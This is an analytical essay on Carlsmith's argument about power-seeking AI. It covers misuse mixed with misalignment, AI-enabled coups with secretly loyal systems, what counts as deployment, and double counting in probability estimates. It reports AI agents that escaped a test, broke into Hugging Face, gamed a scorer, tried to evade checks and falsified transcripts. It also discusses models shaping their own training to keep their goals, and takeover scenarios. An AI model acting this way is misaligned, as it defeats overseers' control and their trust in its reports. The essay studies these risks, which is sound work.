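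An outcome that people chose can still be a catastrophe, depending on what they chose. A long series of sales and approvals doesn't meet Carlsmith's standard of a deliberate, informed choice to share power, because people can agree to every step without considering where the steps lead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that delegating decisions to AI is not a catastrophe while people keep a realistic way to take them back. Christiano told the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually lose that ability. By then, he said, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system that didn't want the change reversed, and these systems would be powerful enough to prevent it.

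Some of Carlsmith's reviewers doubted that even an involuntary loss of power would be so bad. Christian Tarsney gave premise 6 a probability of 80%, and thought it plausible that people in such scenarios were wrong not to give the AI systems power. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because the systems' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. Aschenbrenner's point about values is less reassuring for gradual disempowerment, because if competition determines what the economy produces, the future may not reflect the AI systems' values any more than it reflects ours.

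## Human misuse combined with misaligned AI

People who write about AI disasters often divide them into misuse, misalignment and accidents. A disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. Katja Grace argues in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) that these categories become less helpful when we consider specific scenarios.

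In Grace's example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. With it, his company will thrive instead of struggling. Bob suspects that if businesses keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, just as companies buy petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be a catastrophe for later generations. The systems gather resources and influence, but their only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. They eventually devote everything in the universe to thriving twenty-first-century companies, which makes the future worthless.

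This outcome sounds like misalignment because it satisfies the AI systems' strange values. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, so it also sounds like misuse. Legislators or the technology's makers may also have made a mistake by leaving the choice to Bob. Grace concludes that the disaster needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than an odd exception.

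"Misuse" is a slightly strange word for what Bob does, because he doesn't want a worthless future but accepts one in exchange for a better business. If accepting it counts as wanting it, any company that knowingly deploys a risky system is misusing AI too. Grace's main point still holds, because the disaster has two necessary causes and someone estimating the risk could count it under either.

Carlsmith discussed cases like this with Grace. His definition of misalignment depends on what a system's designers intended, so a customer's motives don't affect it. Bob's systems could therefore satisfy the six premises, although a takeover that took several hundred years would miss the 2070 deadline.

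### Four combinations of human and machine aims

Sorting these cases by two separate questions works better than giving each case a single label. The first question is whether the people involved wanted a harmful outcome. The second is whether an AI pursued a harmful outcome that its designers did not intend. The table gives an invented scenario for each combination of answers.

| | No AI pursues harm against its designers' intent | An AI pursues harm against its designers' intent |
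|---|---|---|
| **The people involved want harm** | Terrorists use a narrow design tool to make a pathogen. | A general stages a coup with AI forces that plan to keep the country for themselves. |
| **The people involved do not want harm** | A faulty warning system leads a president to launch nuclear missiles. | An AI deceives its testers, gets deployed and takes over. |

Carlsmith's argument covers cases like the AI that deceives its testers, but he sets aside cases like the terrorists'. The general's coup is harder to classify. If the AI forces keep control of the country for themselves and go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, all six premises can be true. If the general stays in charge, premise 5 appears to be false, because a person still holds power. Bob's case falls between the general's and the deceived testers', because he foresees the harm but doesn't want it.

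### How misuse and misalignment help each other

A misaligned system has a reason to behave well while it expects people to catch and correct it. Carlsmith thinks such a system might behave well long after deployment, then seek power once other misaligned systems had disrupted civilisation enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Disruption caused by people could create the same opportunity. After a war or a long campaign of sabotage, governments would be less able to monitor AI systems, recall the dangerous ones and reach agreements about them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one, so an attack that damages them could make both harder.

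People can also help a misaligned AI willingly. Carlsmith's list of ways such a system might gain power includes paying people to do illegal work, promising them wealth or health, and winning them over with moral or ideological appeals. The system might also support politicians, companies, dictators or terrorists. Some of these allies would know they were dealing with an AI, and others might think they worked for an ordinary company. Allies would probably matter most while factories, laboratories and armies still depend on human labour, since Carlsmith expects automated infrastructure to be much easier for an AI to control. Unlike the public in a gradual handover of power, these allies want something that most other people would try to stop.

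Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why such allies might be easy to find. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees far cleverer than humans and keeping them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees solve problems in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping people, and would seize power if that got them more food. But they can design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns. Even if everyone knew the danger, some people would use them anyway, and those who refused would lose elections and fall behind their rivals.

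In both mechanisms, the person's aim and the system's aim can be completely different. A dictator might accept an AI's help to win a civil war, while the AI's aim is to gain control of the dictator's data centres. This would be both misuse by the dictator and misalignment in the AI, and an analyst who studied only one of them would miss the other problem.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

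AI could replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers who might otherwise refuse to cooperate, as it could in a gradual loss of human influence. In a coup, the replacements could all be loyal to a single leader. A head of state might push for military AI that puts the leader's orders above the law, and competition with other countries could speed up its adoption.

The head of an AI company could also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to that person. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until some of them controlled an army's weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These are only demonstrations, but they show that the basic idea works.

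Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. A plotter might use them to design weapons without human engineers, any of whom might expose the plan, or to hack into military robots that the state already uses. The plotter might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that were able to stop other forces from intervening.

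If the AI systems obey the plotters during and after the coup, the coup is misuse and falls outside Carlsmith's argument, even though it could be an existential catastrophe. But plotters would find it hard to notice if their AI were misaligned. One commenter on the summary of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters have to trust AI to seize power for them, and can't easily use people to supervise it because most people oppose the plot. An attempted coup could therefore make a takeover by misaligned systems much easier. A plotter who understood this might go ahead anyway, as Carlsmith notes that many people have risked their lives for power, glory or an ideology.

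Participants also discussed whether a successful human coup might make an AI takeover less likely. One argued that if a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys nearly all of it, anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should prefer a human takeover. The argument holds only if human takeovers would replace good and bad futures at the same rate. The reply was that they would mostly replace good ones, because an AI that hands power back to the plotter is probably well aligned.

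Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI takeover would lose all of the future's value, a human takeover would lose 10% of it, and the overall chance of an AI takeover is 20%. Replacing a randomly chosen future with a human takeover would then halve the expected loss from 20% to 10%. But if human coups succeed only in futures where AI is reliable, and the chance of an AI takeover in those futures is 2%, each coup raises the expected loss from 2% to 10%. The reply is convincing about coups that really leave a person in charge.

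The argument is less convincing for coups that only appear to put a human in power. Another commenter asked why humans who helped a misaligned AI take over the United States would stop being useful to it the next day. The AI might keep the leader as a figurehead for international politics and take full control later. For the first few years, this would look exactly like a human takeover. Whether the catastrophe counted as misuse or misalignment would depend on whether it was classified by its first ruler or its final one.

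### Whose intentions define alignment?

Secret loyalties are also a problem for definitions of misalignment that rely on the designers' intentions. If the head of a company orders the loyalty and the engineers build it deliberately, the system behaves as its designers intended. If a foreign spy inserts the same loyalty without the company's knowledge, the designers did not intend it, and the system's objectives are flawed. The system could behave identically in both cases, including during the coup, but only the spy's version would clearly count as misaligned.

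When a user misuses an AI, whether the AI is misaligned can depend on why it helped. A customer might get an AI assistant to plan a burglary, though its designers never meant it to help with one. If the assistant wrongly believed that the customer owned the house, it made a mistake that Carlsmith would not call misalignment. If it understood the crime but cared only about pleasing its user, its objectives were at fault. The designers intended neither result, and the harm to the homeowner would be the same.

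A thief could change the system as well as use it. Carlsmith judges a system by how it responds to information that arrives through the channels its designers intended, not by how it behaves after someone directly changes its internal workings. He says a soldier's loyalty doesn't have to withstand brain surgery. So a model doesn't count as misaligned just because a thief could retrain it to attack people. The retrained model is arguably a new system with the thief as its designer, and is then aligned as long as it does what the thief wants. But a thief who trained the model carelessly might end up with a system that turned on its new owner as well, and the theft would then have caused a misalignment catastrophe.

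LaCroix allows an AI system's principals to include developers, users and the people it affects, so he doesn't have to choose one person whose intentions count. He takes the term from economics, where a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts. He asks whether the system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that. On this view, a stolen model can be aligned with the thief and misaligned with everybody else, which seems a fair description.

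However, each premise in the chain must be either true or false, and knowing that the stolen model is aligned with the thief does not settle whether Premise 4 is true of it. Carlsmith's focus on designers gives an answer in most cases, though sometimes an odd one. Anyone who estimates misuse separately should use the same rule. Otherwise, both estimates may include the same catastrophe, or neither may.

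### Present evidence on misuse

Biological weapons are among the most discussed forms of misuse, because a pathogen can spread far beyond the people who release it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills involved. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

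The main measure was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

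So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The upper end of the plausible range for the effect is stronger evidence, because it makes it unlikely that the models of that time gave beginners an enormous benefit.

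This result does not apply to today's models, which are much more capable, or to experts. The 2025 models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a trained biologist would be more likely than a beginner to notice these errors. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

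On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI was helping people find software flaws very quickly, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

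These statements are more consistent than they first appear. The agency said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and organisations that neglected basic security had less room for error. This agrees with NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals.

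The attackers were using software built to test a client's defences, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. So the problem of users whom the designers never intended to serve has already arisen.

All this evidence concerns people who use AI for their own purposes. The laboratory trial did not test whether a model would pursue an aim of its own, and a rise in attacks does not show whether governments have become less able to contain a misaligned system. Neither kind of evidence measures the chance of a coup, or the chance that an attack does permanent harm to humanity. Better data on misuse would therefore not be enough to estimate the probability of the mixed scenarios.

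### When one risk changes the other

An anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report objected that its framing neglects correlations between catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment. The reviewer put the total risk below 0.001%, but the objection matters more to people who think both risks are substantial.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that people use AI to cause a crisis that cripples several governments. The chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 4% without such a crisis and 14% with one, because nobody would be left to respond properly. The overall chance is then 90% × 4% + 10% × 14% = 5%. An estimator who considered only a world with working governments would answer 4%. Halving the chance of the crisis would reduce the misalignment risk to 4.5% without making any AI system safer.

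Human misuse could also lower the later risk from misalignment. The same reviewer suggested that it might provide the warnings and corrective responses that Carlsmith hopes for. If the crisis frightened governments into strict controls that cut the later risk to 2%, the overall chance would be 3.8%.

Which effect is larger probably depends on the size of the crisis. A government could learn from a limited attack, but not from a crisis that destroyed it. Some of the lessons would also help prevent an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues point out that checking AI systems for secret loyalties, monitoring them for suspicious behaviour and protecting their training from insiders would help against both coups and AI takeovers. Other lessons would not transfer, because rules that keep dangerous models away from criminals do little about a model that deceives its authorised users.

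Misuse doesn't invalidate Carlsmith's multiplication. His probability for premise 5, for example, can average over worlds with and without a misuse crisis. But none of the premises mentions misuse, so an estimator working through them may forget to include it.

### Adding two lists of risks

Mixed scenarios can cause errors in the total even if every probability is correct. Suppose catastrophes needing only misaligned AI have a probability of 4%, those needing only human misuse 3%, and those needing both 2%. These groups don't overlap, so the true total is 9%.

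Suppose one team estimates the misalignment risk, another estimates the misuse risk, and a reader adds the two estimates. The total depends on whether each team counted the cases that involve both.

| What the teams do with mixed cases | Misalignment estimate | Misuse estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leaves them to the other team. | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Only the misalignment team includes them. | 6% | 3% | 9% |
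| Both teams include them. | 6% | 5% | 11% |

If both teams leave them out, the sum is too low by exactly the probability of the mixed cases. If both include them, it is too high by the same amount. In the second case, the reader can correct the error by subtracting the overlap:

P(misalignment or misuse) = P(misalignment) + P(misuse) − P(both)

This gives 6% + 5% − 2% = 9%. The reader can't calculate the 2% from the other two numbers. Assuming that the risks are independent would give an overlap of 6% × 5% = 0.3% and a total of 10.7%, which is still much too high. The general's coup is a single disaster with two causes, one of which makes the other more dangerous, so it doesn't fit the assumption of independence as two unrelated disasters that happened to coincide would.

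Adding a misuse estimate to Carlsmith's 5.1% requires the same care. Suppose the misuse estimate is 3%, and one percentage point of that comes from coups in which AI systems betray the plotters and permanently disempower nearly everyone by 2070. If the six premises hold in all those cases, Carlsmith's figure already includes them. Only the other two percentage points are new, so the total is 7.1% instead of 8.1%.

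If the plotters keep control, premise 5 appears to be false, and the reader should add all three points. So before combining the estimates, the reader has to ask the misuse forecaster who is in charge after the coup.

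## Harm before deployment or without it

An AI system could do harm while its developer is still testing it, or while only the developer's staff use it. Premise 4 concerns only deployed systems, so whether the chain covers such harm depends on what counts as deployment.

Carlsmith defines deployment by real-world influence, but he also compares it to the point where a product launches or ships. If a company tests a chatbot for six months and then sells it, both descriptions give the same deployment date. If a system gains influence without anyone launching it, only the first description applies. A broad reading of "deployed" therefore requires only influence, while a narrow reading also requires that somebody decided to release the system.

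He simplifies by treating deployment as a single moment. OpenAI gave some people early access to its language model GPT-3 and later offered a limited service that it still controlled, so it is hard to name one day as the launch. The line between training and deployment is even less clear for a system that keeps learning while it works.

He calls an escape from testing "unintentional deployment", which supports the broad reading because the phrase would be a contradiction if deployment required a decision.

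### Four cases without a clear launch

The table assumes that premises 1 and 2 are true and that a system seeks power because of a flaw in its objectives and does more than $1 trillion of damage. The truth of premise 4 then depends only on whether the system was deployed.

| Case | Premise 3 | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A system leaves its test environment. | Depends on whether people could easily build other dangerous systems that look attractive | Holds on the broad reading, fails on the narrow one |
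| A developer uses a system only internally. | Can hold, because somebody found the system attractive to use | Holds on the broad reading, fails on the narrow one |
| A system influences its successors during training. | Can hold, and the influence makes it more likely to | Depends on whether a successor is deployed |
| Access to a system widens in small steps. | Can hold, though perhaps only each separate step looked attractive | Holds on both readings once access is wide |

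Carlsmith would rather see a failure before deployment than after it, because developers have more control over a system during testing, and some tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour. But this advantage disappears if the system escapes. He compares a misaligned system to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. A building that stores such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, even though a bridge doesn't have to. He finds the safety record of the most secure biological laboratories and nuclear facilities far from comforting.

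Internal use is easier to fit into the chain. Suppose a company's new model does research better than its staff, and the company decides the model is too valuable to sell. The model plans experiments and advises managers on what to buy. Carlsmith counts influence through people who follow a system's instructions, so on the broad reading the company has deployed the model once managers act on its advice. He also writes "use/deploy" as if the words were interchangeable. A takeover that starts inside the company has to go in the residual only if the estimator insists on the narrow reading.

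When access widens gradually, premise 4 is easy to judge eventually, because a system that runs hospitals and power stations is clearly deployed. Practical PS-alignment is harder to judge because it depends on the inputs a system actually receives, and each extension of access brings new ones. A model that behaves well with a thousand engineers may encounter a situation among a million customers that no engineer tried.

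Suppose a company widens access in 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster. A manager willing to accept a 1% risk might approve every step, although the chance of at least one disaster across all 20 is about 18%. The same manager might have refused to grant full access on the first day. Premise 3 requires only superficial attractiveness, so a system that passed 20 approvals seems to meet it.

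### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were behind it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

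*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of whether AI can exploit software flaws, and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack.

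The agents apparently wanted a passing score. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers legitimately, so they spent much of their effort trying to get round that check, which OpenAI had never built, as far as METR could tell.

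The account of their motive is less certain than the numbers. The investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigation did not cover a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

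Some of this looks like the behaviour in Carlsmith's argument. His warning signs in early systems include breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access to resources and manipulating the channels that deliver rewards. The July agents did the first two and tried hard to do the third. Their objectives also seem to be at fault, because they competently pursued a score in a way that OpenAI did not want.

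The incident does not make premise 4 true, because the damage was far below $1 trillion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes it as the compromise of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. But the incident is a good test of the word "deployed", because nobody at OpenAI had decided to release the agents into Hugging Face's systems. If the same attack had done $2 trillion of damage, premise 4 would still be false on the narrow reading, because the agents were officially taking a test. This is a strong reason to prefer the broad reading.

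Premise 3 compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, and one break-in cannot settle that. The incident does show that an unreleased model is not necessarily unattractive. OpenAI found its internal model useful enough for research, and may have kept it in-house because of cost or caution, or because it wasn't finished.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that one of Google's Gemini models entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using credentials it believed were within the test's scope. If that is right, Gemini made a mistake, while many of the agents at OpenAI knew they were going beyond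 their task. Carlsmith would call only the second kind of behaviour misaligned, though both kinds might look the same to the victims.

He called such incidents warning shots and wanted them to come early, while systems are weak enough to control. But he warned that developers might correct the behaviour they observe without correcting the objectives that caused it.

### Influence on the next model

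A model could seek power in a misaligned way before anyone uses it. During training, a developer scores what the model does and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, so each answer has a small effect on later versions. A model that understands this could choose its answers so that training leaves one of its goals unchanged. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes preventing changes to one's objectives among the forms of power that agents have reason to seek.

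A model might believe one answer is right but expect its developer to reward another. If it keeps giving the answer it believes, training may make it less honest, so it might give the other answer to try to preserve its honesty.

This model is protecting a good goal, probably one its developer wanted it to have. But the same reasoning would work equally well for a model with a bad goal, and the developer would see the same answer in both cases.

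The plan could also fail to protect the goal if the model misunderstood its own training, the way the July agents misunderstood how their test was scored.

Behaviour during testing can also shape later generations without any foresight. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to vary their behaviour at random, so some still passed.

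The premise chain already includes most catastrophes that begin with a model influencing its successor's training. If a model passes a bad goal to its successor, and the developer releases the successor, which then takes over, all six premises can be true. Such influence also makes premise 3 more likely, because a safe system is harder to build if previous systems interfere with its training. An estimator who added training-time influence to Carlsmith's 5% as a separate risk would count many of these cases twice.

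The chain may leave out cases in which nobody releases the successor either. A company might let each model design the next, until one of them gains control of the company's computers and then of much else. Andrš points out that when AI systems create new versions of themselves, they often do so through internal deployment. So on the broad reading, premise 4 can be true of the last model as soon as it has influence in the outside world, but on the narrow reading it would remain false until the takeover.

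### The same question in European law

The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to look for and limit serious risks in their most advanced models. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that nobody has placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Lawyers therefore disagree about "placing on the market" much as readers of Carlsmith might disagree about "deployed".

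Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher in Brussels, told Joana Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions. The law firm Weil says that the Act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects individuals' rights. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 begin when a model is placed on the market, but that OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

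Others read the law more broadly. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that a general-purpose model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into internal systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

The European Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. Yet the Commission also told Joana Soares that developers' duties begin when a model's large pre-training run starts and last until the model is retired, which suggests that a model can fall under the Act long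 before any launch.

According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information. On 6 December, Stanciuc cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

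A narrow reading matters more in law than in a probability estimate. If the law excludes a model, its developer may have no duty to report what the model did. Herbosch argues that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. An estimator can read "deployed" narrowly without distorting the estimate, as long as they count the excluded cases in the residual.

### What the broad reading still leaves out

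In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares's main example of a catastrophe outside Carlsmith's conditions was the escape of a system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Carlsmith had offered this example in his question, so Soares was partly agreeing with a suggestion.

Soares thinks that overpowering everyone else mainly requires high-quality thinking, which a sufficiently advanced system would have. With an internet connection, such a system could obtain money anonymously and hire people to do physical work. If he is right, official deployment would add little to what the system could do once it escaped.

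Carlsmith accepts that some systems might escape, but he expects the main danger to come from developers who are increasingly tempted to deploy systems that performed well in tests. He also does not assume that one system will become far more capable than all the others, so an escaped system might face opponents with factories, armies and comparable AI. The disagreement about escapes is therefore largely about how much one system could achieve if it started with nothing.

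A defender of the six premises could reply that escapes are already covered. An escaped system has real-world influence, so on the broad reading it is deployed, and if it takes over, premises 4 to 6 can all be true. This is a good reply about premise 4, but premise 3 separately requires the dangerous systems in its comparison to be "at least superficially attractive to deploy", and escaping doesn't make a system attractive to deploy.

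The following invented figures show when this matters. They give the years of work that each type of APS system would take.

| Type of system | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 10 |
| Power-seeking, but attractive to deploy | 9 | 3 |
| Power-seeking and plainly unattractive | 3 | 3 |

In both worlds, a laboratory builds the unattractive type after three years. The system lies to its testers and sabotages their experiments, so the laboratory plans to scrap it. Before that happens, it escapes and eventually takes over.

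In world A, building a safe system is only slightly harder than building a dangerous one that looks attractive, so premise 3 is false. The catastrophe is then part of the residual, even if the estimator reads "deployed" broadly. In world B, premise 3 is true because building a safe system is much harder than building the attractive but dangerous systems that people could have built. Premise 4 refers to any deployed APS system, so the system that escaped can make it true if "deployed" is read broadly. The chain then includes the catastrophe, even though nobody wanted to deploy the system that caused it.

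The reply therefore accounts for some escapes but leaves out others that are plausible. A model has to exist before anyone can train it to behave well, so developers probably build unattractive systems routinely on the way to attractive ones.

The incidents of 2026 are evidence of how often systems escape, but not of how likely an escape is to end in catastrophe. If developers lost control of a system ten times a year until 2070, and each escape had an independent one in 10,000 chance of ending in a takeover, the total risk would be about 4.3%. At one in a million, it would be 0.04%. The chance per escape would also rise as systems become more capable and fall as containment improves. An estimator could not simply add the result to Carlsmith's 5.1%, because on the broad reading the premises already cover escapes in worlds like B.

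## How overlapping premises count the same evidence twice

Carlsmith's premises overlap a good deal. Premise 4 can't be true unless premise 1 is, and premise 5 is about the same power-seeking as premise 4. Multiplying their probabilities can still give the right answer, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. This is hard in practice, because people may judge a later premise without taking the earlier ones into account, or reuse evidence that already shaped an earlier answer.

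### Why overlapping wording does no harm

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, assuming A)

and a third claim C adds another factor, P(C, assuming A and B). The rule makes no exception for claims that overlap. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and an absent-minded author lists "it will rain tomorrow" as two separate premises. If the first is true, the second is certain, so the product is 30% × 100% = 30%, which is correct. Someone who forgets the assumption and writes 30% both times gets 9%.

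Premises 4 and 5 work the same way. Assuming the first three premises, Carlsmith's numbers give a 26% chance (65% × 40%) that misaligned systems cause over $1 trillion of damage and go on to disempower humanity. Soares remarked that a trillion dollars isn't a huge sum these days and offered to use $10 trillion instead. Fewer futures would pass the higher threshold, so premise 4 might fall to 52%. But those that did would be closer to disempowerment, so premise 5 should rise to 50%, keeping the product at 26%. An estimator who lowered premise 4 but left premise 5 at 40% would get 21%, just from rewording a premise.

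Some reviewers found this sort of adjustment difficult. Ben Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he struggled to judge premises 4 and 5 separately because he didn't know what $1 trillion of damage should look like. The damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would be much more frightening signs than others. He would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he also said he had been thinking about revising premise 5, because futures with a trillion dollars of damage and futures with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed in his estimate.

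### A careless world and a careful one

Premises often share a common cause, a background fact that makes several of them true or false together. Suppose the world is either careless or careful about AI, with equal probability. An argument has three premises, each 80% likely in the careless world and 20% likely in the careful one. Within either world, the premises are independent.

If careless and careful worlds are equally likely, and each of three premises independently has an 80% chance of holding in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one, then each premise has an overall probability of 50% × 80% + 50% × 20% = 50%. Multiplying the three overall probabilities gives 12.5%. But all three premises hold in 80% × 80% × 80% = 51.2% of careless worlds and 20% × 20% × 20% = 0.8% of careful ones, which averages to 26%, more than twice as much.

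The chain rule also gives 26% if the estimator updates on each premise before judging the next. Premise 1 is four times as likely in a careless world as in a careful one, so if it is true, the chance of a careless world rises from 50% to 80%. Premise 2 then has a probability of 80% × 80% + 20% × 20% = 68%. If premise 2 is also true, the chance of a careless world rises again.

| Premise | Chance of a careless world, given the earlier premises | Probability of the premise |
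|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 76.5% |

The product is 50% × 68% × 76.5% = 26%. The person who got 12.5% estimated each premise correctly on its own, but kept the third at 50% after assuming the first two, which are both much more common in careless worlds.

A common cause can also make the naive product too high, if it pushes two premises in opposite directions. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers suspected that developers might need to understand or control an AI's goals before they could build very capable systems. If developers learn how, premise 1 (people can build APS systems) becomes more likely, but premise 3 (safe ones are much harder to build) becomes less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they learn how. If they do, premise 1 is 80% likely and premise 3 is 20% likely, and if they don't, the figures are reversed. Each premise is 50% likely overall,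 so multiplying them gives 25%, but the chance that both are true is 80% × 20% = 16% in either case.

### Using the same evidence again

The next example uses just two of the premises from the careless and careful worlds, and adds some evidence. In it, a survey finds that most AI developers skip their own safety tests. This result is four times as likely in the careless world as in the careful one, so it raises the estimator's probability of the careless world from 50% to 80%, or from odds of 1:1 to 4:1.

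With the survey, the first premise has a probability of 80% × 80% + 20% × 20% = 68%. The combined estimate then depends on how the estimator judges the second premise.

One estimator ignores the link between the premises and gives the second one 68% too. The total is 68% × 68% = 46%.

Another way to estimate the second premise is to assume that the first is true. The first premise also favours the careless world by four to one, so the odds of a careless world rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94.1%. The second premise then has a probability of 94.1% × 80% + 5.9% × 20% = 76.5%, and the probability that both premises hold is 68% × 76.5% = 52%. This is correct because both premises hold in 64% of careless worlds and 4% of careful ones, and 80% × 64% + 20% × 4% = 52%.

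A third estimator makes the same update, then applies the survey again, although the starting odds of 4:1 already included it. This double counting raises the odds from 16:1 to 64:1, a probability of 98.5%. The second premise becomes 98.5% × 80% + 1.5% × 20% = 79.1%, and the total is 68% × 79.1% = 54%.

In the correct calculation, the survey raises the probability of the first premise from 50% to 68% and of the second from 68% to 76.5%. An author can therefore cite the same evidence under two premises without making a mistake. The evidence is counted twice when the author adjusts the second estimate for it even though the starting point for that estimate already took it into account. Readers often can't tell from the text whether an author has done this.

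Reassuring evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the survey had found that most developers test thoroughly, lowering the chance of a careless world to 20%. The first premise is then 20% × 80% + 80% × 20% = 32% likely. Assuming that it is true raises the chance of a careless world to 50%, so the second premise is 50% likely and the correct total is 32% × 50% = 16%. An estimator who applies the survey again lowers the second premise to 32% and gets a total of about 10%.

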